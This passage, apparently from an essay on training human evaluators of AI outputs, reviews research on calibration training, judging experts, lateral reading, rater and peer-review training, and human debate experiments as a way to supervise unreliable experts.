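The organiser calculates the three parts by first grouping the evaluator's judgements by the probability she stated. *Calibration error* is the squared difference between that probability and the share of claims in the group that were true, averaged over all her judgements. *Resolution* is the squared difference between each group's share of true claims and the base rate *b*, the share of true claims in the whole set, averaged in the same way. It measures discrimination, so higher is better. *Uncertainty* is *b*(1 − *b*), which the evaluator can't change because it depends only on the claims.

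The formula follows from the same rearrangement used to prove that the Brier score is proper. If the evaluator gave each claim in a group the probability *p*, and a share *s* of those claims were true, her average penalty for the group is (*p* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*). The first term is the group's calibration error. The second term, averaged over all the groups, equals uncertainty minus resolution.

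Suppose half the claims are true, and an evaluator rates each one at either 90% or 10%. Of the claims she rates at 90%, 70% are true, and of those she rates at 10%, 30% are true. Her ratings are 20 points off in both groups, so her calibration error is 0.2², or 0.04. Her resolution is also 0.04, because the share of true claims in each group is 20 points from the base rate of 50%. Uncertainty is 0.25, so her Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25. Her overconfidence cancels out her skill, and she would have scored the same by saying 50% every time.

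| Evaluator | Says | Right | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% or 10% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| After calibration training | 70% or 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| After learning the subject | 90% or 10% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| After both | 80% or 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Calibration training can bring the evaluator's score down to 0.21 without making her any better at telling true claims from false ones. More calibration training won't lower it further, so to get below 0.21 she has to learn something about the claims.

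The wording of the question affects these measurements. Stone and Opel point out that if people give a verdict and then their confidence in it, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees did, resolution measures whether they can tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones. The evaluator in the example is always 90% sure of her verdict, so by that measure she has no resolution. Asking for the probability that the claim is true avoids this problem, because resolution then measures how well she can tell true claims from false ones.

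Stone and Opel tested whether different kinds of training affect different parts of the score. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history, and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, some students received their own calibration curve and advice on avoiding extreme numbers, some heard a half-hour lecture on the two periods' styles, and the rest did an unrelated task.

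On the hard slides, the students who saw their calibration curves reduced their overconfidence from 19 percentage points to 11, but their accuracy rose only from 56% to 58%. The lecture raised accuracy from 57% to 71% and improved discrimination, but the students who received it remained about 18 points overconfident. On the easy slides, the lecture group's overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11. Learning about art seems to have increased their confidence at least as much as their accuracy.

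The evidence for better calibration is weaker than the evidence for less overconfidence. Students who saw their curves reduced their calibration error on the hard slides, but their improvement was not reliably larger than that of the group with no training. On the easy slides, the same students went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, as expected if they had mostly learned to report lower confidence on all slides.

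A sensible evaluator can also have a poor calibration curve. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that an evaluator who regards a set of events as interchangeable, and doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes along, should expect to be well calibrated only if she also regards the events as independent. Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims about an obscure chemical, and the evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that its source is sound and all the claims are true, and a 30% chance that they are all false. She is right to give each claim 70%, but either all of them will turn out true or none will. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". That seems too strong if the practice items are unrelated, as general-knowledge questions mostly are. Their result is a better objection to judging an evaluator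 on one batch of claims from the same source.

### Two experiments on trainee doctors

Calibration training would suit medicine, because a doctor who knows when she might be wrong can order another test or ask a colleague. Two experiments at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam reached different conclusions about whether feedback helps.

For *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), Staal, Katarya and colleagues recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options for each, including "no abnormality", and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All the interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without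 feedback.

| Feedback during practice | Accuracy on the test | Average confidence (0–10) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

The last column gives R², which measures how closely the relationship between confidence and accuracy followed a straight line, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect fit. Feedback improved the fit, but it was still loose, and Staal and colleagues give no significance test for the differences in R². R² is an imperfect measure of calibration, because the fit would be perfect even if every doctor's confidence were exactly 20 points too high.

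The experiment doesn't show whether the interns became better at judging their own confidence or only better at reading X-rays. If confidence is read as a percentage, the interns without feedback were about 8 points overconfident, and those who learned only whether they were right were about 1 point underconfident. But the second group's accuracy was 16 points higher than the first's, while its confidence was only about 6 points higher. The gain in accuracy would have eliminated overconfidence even if both groups had been equally confident. The feedback both taught interns to read X-rays and informed them about their own performance, so the design can't separate the two effects. A group that saw only its calibration curve, with no information about individual X-rays, would have helped to separate them.

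Feedback made no difference to the fit on difficult X-rays, where R² was between 0.01 and 0.02 in all three groups. The test included only two such cases, so this is very weak evidence.

Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, found no overall benefit from feedback. They gave 12 written cases to 69 doctors in their first year of general practice training. About half saw the correct diagnosis after each case and compared it with their own, while the others went straight to the next case. Accuracy was 43% with feedback and 42% without it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 with feedback and 0.42 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

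Kuhn and colleagues found that feedback lowered doctors' confidence mainly in diagnoses that were correct. For these, average confidence was 5.9 out of 9 with feedback and 6.5 without, and the doctors who received feedback were significantly more underconfident. For wrong diagnoses, feedback made almost no difference (5.1 with feedback and 5.3 without). The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. They attribute the result to doctors becoming more cautious in general, even about correct diagnoses, after repeatedly seeing their mistakes.

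The experiments' results may differ because the doctors could learn more from the X-rays than from the written cases. The X-rays repeatedly showed the same five conditions, so an intern who had misread a collapsed lung could do better on the next one. The 12 written cases each had a different diagnosis, from pregnancy to multiple sclerosis, so learning from a mistake on one was little help with the next. The experiments used different participants, levels of difficulty and measures of calibration, which could also explain the difference. Neither experiment gave the doctors a calibration curve, so neither tested the training that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had used.

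### An hour of training for forecasters

The largest trials were part of the forecasting tournaments in which Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) described the first two years, and Chang, Chen and colleagues analysed all four, from September 2011 to May 2015, in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Each year, volunteers could forecast 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to training or to a control group, and returning volunteers stayed in the same group.

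The training never took more than an hour. It explained the difference between calibration and resolution, and it also taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened before, average independent estimates, update in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and watch for common biases. In the first year, a separate module taught people to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions, much as intelligence analysts already did. The organisers merged the two modules in the second year. In the third, they added advice to forecasters on choosing questions where they had an advantage, and on political matters such as who holds power and what those people want.

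Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the control group's. This gain is modest, but large for an hour of training, particularly as each tournament lasted about seven to ten months. Chang and colleagues think more intensive training could achieve more. Practice and cognitive ability also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

Unlike the experiments with calibration curves, the trial tested many lessons together, and Chang and colleagues say that future work should find out which of them help. An overall Brier score isn't enough to tell. In the example above, calibration training alone improved the evaluator's score by 16%, so a gain of 6 to 11% could come from better-adjusted confidence, better discrimination or both. The participants were also unusually keen. About two-thirds had done graduate study, and the analysis included only people who attempted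 more than 30 questions in a year. Contractors who rate AI answers for an hourly wage might benefit less from the same training.

Shorter training has had some success too. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice describe an exploratory study in which 153 business students forecast American college football in an 11-week tournament. They report that less than half an hour with the more challenging version of their app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.

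### Knowing when to pass

Calibration training can help an evaluator decide when not to give a verdict, even if it doesn't make her any better at telling true from false. Suppose she gets 1 point for a right verdict, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for passing. If her chance of being right is *p*, she can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%, so she should pass on anything less certain. More generally, if a right verdict earns *r* points and a wrong one loses *w*, the threshold is *w*/(*r* + *w*). An organiser can raise the threshold by increasing the penalty for wrong verdicts.

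The rule works only if her confidence matches her accuracy. The evaluator who says 90% but is right 70% of the time will answer every claim, expecting to gain 0.6 points on each. She will instead lose 0.2 points per claim on average, or about 20 points over 100 claims. After calibration training she says 70%, passes every time and scores 0, which avoids the loss but gives nobody any information about the claims.

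To benefit much from passing, she also needs to know which of her verdicts are doubtful. Suppose she would be right on 90% of 40 familiar claims and 60% of 60 unfamiliar ones. If she can tell the two groups apart, she answers the familiar claims, gets 36 right and 4 wrong, and earns 24 points. If she can't, she might say 72%, her average accuracy, for every claim. She would then be perfectly calibrated across the 100 claims but would pass on all of them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees still lacked this sensitivity to difficulty, so a good calibration curve doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will pass on the right claims.

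Overconfident people may also use less of the help available to them. In *Thinking without knowing*, Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023) found that students playing blackjack made larger bets and used fewer of the hints offered if they were more confident than their knowledge of the game justified. One of their two studies manipulated confidence, which makes it more likely that confidence caused the behaviour. Similarly, an evaluator who overestimates her understanding of a medical answer may be less likely to pass it to a doctor.

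An organiser can also take away the option to skip tasks, as Google reportedly did with its Gemini raters in 2024. Under the new instructions that Engadget described, raters could skip a prompt only if it was missing a large part of the information or contained harmful content requiring special consent. One contractor objected, saying they had thought skipping was meant to give the task to someone better. Google said that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood, and that the ratings, taken together, helped it measure how well its systems were working.

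The contractor's objection is strongest if a better-qualified rater is available. If nobody suitable will ever see the prompt, skipping it leaves a gap in the data, and a rating of the formatting may be better than nothing. Raters had to note that they lacked the relevant knowledge, and if the organiser uses that note to set aside their opinion on the substance, the effect is much like skipping the prompt. But if the organiser averages their rating with everyone else's, raters who know they are guessing cannot keep the guess out of the result.

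## Which methods of checking and reasoning can be taught?

After calibration training, an evaluator knows roughly how often she is right, but to be right more often she has to find out more about the claims. Trainers rarely have time to teach her medicine or physics, but they can teach general methods, such as looking into who is making a claim, comparing her ratings with an expert's, or searching systematically for flaws.

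People have long wondered whether they can judge a speaker without understanding the subject. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) takes up a modern version, in which a layperson has to choose between two experts who contradict each other.

### Five clues about an expert

Goldman assumes that the layperson can't become an expert in time and has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on. He compares her to a juror who didn't see the crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman considers five similar clues about experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests, and their track record.

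Laypeople have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they usually can't check the premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something from how two experts debate. If one expert has a reply to every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more about the subject. But the layperson can't tell whether the replies are good, so an expert who answers every objection badly will look just as strong. Goldman also warns against relying much on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

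The agreement of other experts seems more objective, but its value depends on how they reached their opinions. Suppose expert X endorses a claim. By Bayes' rule, the layperson should multiply her odds that the claim is true by the probability that X would endorse it if it were true, divided by the probability that X would endorse it if it were false. If expert Y endorses it too, she should multiply her odds again by

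P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1, and Y's opinion adds no evidence to X's. This is obvious for a disciple who believes everything his guru believes. Goldman points out that it also holds for someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

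In the following example, the layperson starts at 50%, and X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

| Second expert | Agrees with X when X is right | Agrees with X when X is wrong | Layperson's confidence if both endorse the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80% |
| Follows X blindly | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Reads X's argument and looks for flaws | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Works independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |

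A small group of independent experts can therefore be better evidence than a large group who all learned their opinion from the same person. But a layperson can only use this if she knows who influenced whom, and she seldom does. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea. However, he denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower's opinion could be informative if she compared several experts' records before deciding whom to follow. Her choice would then be evidence about that expert, even if she now believes everything he says.

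Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those experts consider fundamental. If the whole field is mistaken, its credentials certify that people have learned the mistake. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

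An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies chose to fund research on the more promising drugs. A layperson also can't use the gap to work out which favourable reports are wrong. Knowing about interests doesn't help her choose between two experts who both have something to gain, and she will find it very hard to notice a bias that everyone in a field shares.

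Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best clue to whether they can be trusted. Laypeople can sometimes check it without expert knowledge, because a claim only experts can judge today may become easy for anyone to judge later. In 2000, most people could only have guessed whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether it works after the repair. An expert who keeps getting such things right when there were thousands of possible answers probably isn't just lucky. The layperson can then also place some trust in people whom that expert trained or recommends.

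But experts' track records are often unavailable, and a juror can't look one up during a trial. A track record also covers only claims that somebody eventually settled, and the expert may be much worse at judging unsettled ones.

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed" and asks what kinds of education would make laypeople better at judging expertise. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, because experts have a large advantage from their training, and it also rejects the search for a general way to pick the right expert. Whether people can be taught to use the clues better is partly an empirical question, which researchers have tested most directly with websites.

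### Leaving the page

Most people judge an unfamiliar website by reading it carefully, so the site's owners control what they see. Professional fact-checkers usually leave the site almost immediately and open new tabs to find out what others have written about the organisation behind it, a method researchers call *lateral reading*.

Education Week (2023) gives the example of ILSI, a nutrition research organisation with ties to food companies. Even a thorough reading of ILSI's website won't reveal that Mars left because it didn't "want to be involved in advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021, though both facts are easy to find elsewhere. The article adds that award-winning academics are also fooled by websites outside their own fields, so general intelligence and education are evidently not enough to prevent this.

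Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested whether schools could teach the technique. Final-year students in Lincoln, Nebraska, received six hours of lessons in their government classes, according to the researchers' own account in Daily Legal News (2025). The students learned to ask which organisation was behind a claim, whether it had a conflict of interest, and what its credentials were. These questions put several of Goldman's clues into practice. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, the research group's summary, reports that the trial assigned whole classrooms at random and tested students repeatedly. Students who received the lessons became significantly better at judging whether online content was credible. Stanford Graduate School of Education describes the trial as the first randomised experiment on the curriculum in an urban school district.

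Students reportedly "nearly doubled" in ability, which could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. A meta-analysis of 64 controlled experiments gives a better idea of the effect's size. Teaching people to assess sources improved their performance by an average of 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above roughly two-thirds of the untrained group. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared. But results varied so much across experiments that a new one could plausibly find anything from a small harm (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17).

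Recent trials give less reason to expect the benefit to last. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a study of 459 Swedish upper secondary students, in which short lessons had no long-term effect on how well students told credible news from misleading news.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a larger trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. Some participants learned to read laterally about a news outlet, and others learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both methods produced small improvements, some of which were not distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, all groups had improved, and the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the control group. Without the control group, the researchers could easily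 have concluded that the training was still working.

The six hours of lessons in Nebraska may have worked better than shorter training because students had time to practise until the technique became a habit, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure. Lateral reading mainly helps evaluators decide which sources to believe. They still need some way to judge the claim if a good source makes a mistake or two good sources disagree.

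### Teaching raters an expert's standard

Employers and medical schools often need several people to rate performances for which there is no answer key. One rater's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, so trainers use *frame-of-reference training* to give everyone the same standard. They explain what each part of the rating covers and describe poor, average and excellent performance. Raters then practise on examples that experts have already scored, compare their ratings with the experts', and discuss the differences. Researchers proposed this method in 1981 as an alternative to warning raters about common errors, an approach that had produced inconsistent results.

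Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt with more than four times as many studies. They concluded that frame-of-reference training is effective at improving accuracy. But in this field "accuracy" usually means closeness to experts' scores, because researchers have nothing better to compare the ratings with.

Suppose three people are learning to rate the accuracy of medical answers from 1 to 5. Expert physicians have scored four answers for them to practise on, but one score is wrong. The physicians gave answer D a 4 because it cited several studies, and they didn't notice that the studies' findings differed from the answer's claims.

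| Answer | Score it deserves | Experts' score | Raters before training | Raters after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, cites nothing | 5 | 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 4 |
| B: correct, cites studies | 5 | 5 | 5, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 5 |
| C: wrong, cites nothing | 1 | 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| D: wrong, cites studies | 1 | 4 | 1, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |

After training, the raters' average distance from the experts' scores falls from 1.25 points to 0.17, and they agree with each other much more closely. Both measures greatly overstate the improvement, because the raters' average distance from the correct scores barely changes, from 1.00 to 0.92. The raters have become better at judging A, B and C but much worse at judging D, where they now share the experts' mistake. One of them had scored D correctly before the training.

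If the experts are usually right and the raters usually aren't, this still does more good than harm. The danger is greatest when the experts can't check the answers either, because a trainer then has no way to notice rows like the last one. Practice examples are safer when their scores are based on established facts rather than a panel's opinion.

An experiment by McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, shows that in practice, too, raters can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. It tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately, against a more carefully designed control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The lessons about how to rate increased agreement but not accuracy, so an organiser who measured only agreement would have overestimated their value.

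Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work, even by its own standard. In Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, 47 surgeons assessed trainees' suturing and knot tying. Surgeons randomly assigned to the training did not do significantly better than the others. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit. Surgeons may also have less to gain than other raters, since they already know what a good knot looks like.

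### Finding errors in research papers

Researchers who review papers for scientific journals often have to judge work they can't repeat. They usually can't inspect the raw data, but they can look for flaws in the study's design. Trainers can test this skill more objectively than most rating skills by inserting errors into a paper and counting how many a reviewer finds.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested training on reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They took three published papers, disguised them, and added nine major errors and five minor ones to each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial, another received similar materials to study at home, and a control group got no training. Everyone who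 continued reviewed a second paper two to three months later and a third about six months after that.

| Result | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| Quality of the second review (1–5) | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

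Training helped reviewers find about one more error, but they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. The quality of their reviews improved by less than the 0.4 points the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. For the third paper, the differences in errors found were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well the reviewers had done at the start. More than 80% of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

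*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found that reviewers were most likely to notice biased randomisation, where researchers assign patients to treatments in a way that makes the groups unequal. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were less reliable at spotting errors about the context of a study. A trainer could therefore increase the total number of errors people find by drilling them on randomisation, without making them better at finding other kinds of error.

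A later review of the evidence adds little independent support. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covers ten randomised trials and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer review. Its evidence on finding errors comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7. These figures nearly match the results for the BMJ trial's third paper, so they almost certainly come from that trial.

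Longer training looks more promising, but the evidence is weaker. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, studied doctoral students in Berlin who took a course of about 18 weeks. It included 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, where small groups worked with an experienced mentor to review papers that the BMJ was still considering. Each student reviewed one paper alone before the course and another after it. Two editors rated the quality of these reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing which were written before the course.

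The average rating rose from 3.47 to 3.83. Of the 78 students who finished, 46 improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from other parts of their doctoral studies. Rohmann and colleagues think these factors are unlikely to explain much of the improvement, because students who were older or had done more reviews before the course scored little or no better at the start. But in the earlier BMJ trial, the control group's scores rose by 0.17 points without any training. The two studies used slightly different scores and very different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the course may not have caused the entire 0.36-point rise.

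An editor's rating is also an indirect measure of whether a reviewer found the real problems. A randomised trial at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, found that people who grade reviews are biased in favour of longer ones. The Berlin students' typical review grew from 666 words to 784, which may have raised their ratings. Planted errors would have measured more directly whether reviewers found problems, but only for the kinds of flaws that were planted.

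Students' confidence in their ability to review papers rose from 2.5 to 3.9 out of 5. This may be good if it makes them more willing to review, as the researchers hope. The study didn't compare each student's confidence with the errors they missed, so it can't show whether the increase was justified.

### More accurate, or only more suspicious?

In the BMJ trial, every test paper was flawed enough to deserve rejection, so a reviewer who had learned only to reject more papers would have improved. Trained reviewers did find more of the planted errors, which suggests that they learned more than that. But the researchers didn't count mistaken objections to sound parts of the papers, so the training may have increased those too. By the third paper, the home-study group no longer had a clear advantage in finding errors, but 91% of the group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the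 control group.

Organisers have to include sound claims in the test to tell whether training has made evaluators better at distinguishing sound claims from flawed ones or just more suspicious. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 flawed claims and 100 sound ones. If training leads her to reject more of the flawed claims, she may have become better at telling the two apart, or she may be rejecting more claims of both kinds.

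| Evaluator | Flawed claims rejected | Sound claims rejected | Verdicts right | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.1 |
| After becoming more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.1 |
| After learning to tell them apart | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.7 |

If the test had contained only flawed claims, both kinds of training would have appeared to raise her score from 60% to 80%. The last column is a standard measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. It is calculated as

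*d′* = *z*(share of flawed claims rejected) − *z*(share of sound claims rejected)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. The measure assumes that evaluators have an internal sense of how suspicious a claim is, that this sense varies in a bell-shaped way for both kinds of claim, and that they reject anything above some threshold. Moving the threshold changes both percentages but leaves *d′* the same.

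Extra suspicion does much more damage when flawed claims are rare. If only 100 of 1,000 claims were flawed, the more suspicious evaluator would catch 20 more of them but wrongly reject another 180 sound ones. Her accuracy would fall from 78% to 62%. This could still be worthwhile if accepting a flawed claim did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, as it might for medical advice. But an organiser who wants that can tell evaluators to be stricter without running a training course.

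Lie-detection training is especially open to this problem. Training that covers only the signs of lying gives interviewers many new reasons to disbelieve people but no new reasons to believe them. Many honest people hesitate or get details wrong, so the interviewers may catch more liars simply because they accuse more people. Reporting accuracy separately for lies and truths reveals this effect, which a single overall figure can hide. Teaching interviewers what honest accounts tend to contain might make the training less one-sided.

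Debiasing games can mislead in a similar way. Players make decisions, find out how a common bias affected them, and try again. If every problem is a trap, where the obvious answer is wrong, players can do well by rejecting whatever answer first comes to mind. Outside the game, the first answer is often right, as it was for the experienced fire commanders Klein studied. A fair test would mix traps with problems where the obvious answer is right, and check that players improve on the traps without getting worse on the rest.

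### Looking for evidence against every answer

Intelligence analysts use a method called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. It is less one-sided because analysts have to look for evidence against every explanation. They list all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

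Suppose an AI system claims that a faulty software update took down a company's website, and an evaluator wants to compare that explanation with a hardware failure and a cyberattack.

| Evidence | Faulty update | Hardware failure | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site went down suddenly | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Every server failed at the same moment | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Servers without the update failed too | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |

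The table shows that the other explanations predict the sudden failure just as well as a faulty update does, so the failure doesn't favour the AI system's claim over them. The evaluator now has reason to doubt the claim and to take one of the alternatives more seriously. The method can also make her more confident in the claim, if the evidence counts against the alternatives.

Counting the entries can mislead her, though, because evidence varies in strength. For example, two weak pieces of evidence might count against the first explanation, each twice as likely if the second is true, while one strong piece counts against the second, 20 times as likely if the first is true. If the pieces are independent and the explanations began equally probable, the first is now 20/(2 × 2) = 5 times as probable as the second. An analyst who only counted would choose the second, because it has just one piece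 of evidence against it. Filling in the table also won't reveal an explanation she didn't think of or correct her misunderstanding of a piece of evidence.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff improved people's calibration by asking them for a reason against each answer, which gives some support to the central idea. But writing down one reason is much quicker than filling in a table, so their result doesn't show that the full procedure is worth an evaluator's time.

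### Choosing what to teach

An organiser should choose a method according to the mistakes her evaluators make. If they trust polished websites, lateral reading is the obvious method to teach. If they notice the same problems but disagree about how serious those problems are, they need a common standard, which frame-of-reference training can provide. That training won't help much if they all overlook the same flaw, particularly if the experts overlook it too.

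The trials leave different gaps for each method, so an organiser who wants to know whether her own training works should measure different things.

| Method | Clearest improvement | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | Telling credible sources from unreliable ones | Whether the benefit lasts for months |
| Frame-of-reference training | Closeness to experts' scores | Accuracy on items where facts, not experts, settle the score |
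| Short courses for reviewers | Finding planted errors and rejecting flawed papers | How often reviewers reject sound papers |
| Long courses for reviewers | Editors' ratings and reviewers' own confidence | How much a similar group improves without the course |

A researcher could cover most of these gaps with one fairly simple trial. She would assign evaluators to training at random, give everyone a mix of claims she knows to be sound or flawed, and ask for a verdict and a probability on each. Testing them again several months later on new claims would show whether they had kept the skill or only remembered the examples.

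## Can people be trained to judge debates between AI systems?

An evaluator who checks sources or compares hypotheses still has to find the flaws in a claim herself. Debate adds an opponent who knows as much as the person making the claim and wins by exposing its flaws. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried this with human debaters, using science-fiction stories that the debaters, but not the judges, had read.

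In one debate, the question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater had to argue that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the other that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge began by giving each answer a 50% chance. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and included short quotations that the judge knew were genuine. After that they took turns. At the end of each round, the judge asked any questions they had, gave new probabilities, and chose whether to continue.

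The first debater quoted a passage in which Cuban agents complain that a Russian has framed them. The second quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge found this more convincing and lowered the probability of the scapegoat answer to 30%. Over the next two rounds, the first debater pointed out that the arms sale came earlier in the story, and quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The second debater kept quoting the sale and never contested this. The judge finished 99% sure of the scapegoat answer, which was correct.

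Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. When a consultant argued that Pashkov wanted to trouble the Americans, there was no opponent to bring up the invoice, and the judge didn't reach the right answer. Michael and colleagues regard consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a non-expert hears from one expert who may be wrong, but the consultant deliberately argues for the wrong answer half the time.

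### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to sustain

A liar has to defend every claim that a false answer rests on, but an opponent needs to find only one that fails. Suppose the answer rests on ten claims, nine of them true. An opponent who knows the subject can point out the false one, so the judge has to check one claim instead of ten. If the liar defends it with further claims, the opponent can attack the weakest of those. An honest debater faces the same attacks but can answer each of them truthfully.

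If this is right, a claim that survives a debate deserves more trust than the same claim from a consultant, because a capable opponent would have attacked it if they could. The judge in the Pashkov debate reasoned this way, citing the second debater's failure to contest the evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, also hoped that AI systems trained to win debates would learn not to make claims an equally able opponent could refute.

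The argument holds only if the opponent can find the false claim and the judge can recognise a good refutation. Irving and his co-authors wanted judges to vote against any debater whose opponent caught them lying. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule because debaters arguing for the correct answer sometimes misread the story, and at least one of them lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

### From online workers to a university debate team

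Early experiments found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates that consisted of two short arguments shown side by side. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for a right or wrong answer to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. They could include up to three quotations and did not respond to the opposing argument.

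The 194 judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right, and learned the result immediately. They had 90 seconds to look through the story. In different rounds they saw the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. They were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of them said they mistrusted the arguments. According to Michael and colleagues, a later experiment that allowed each side one refutation also found no significant benefit.

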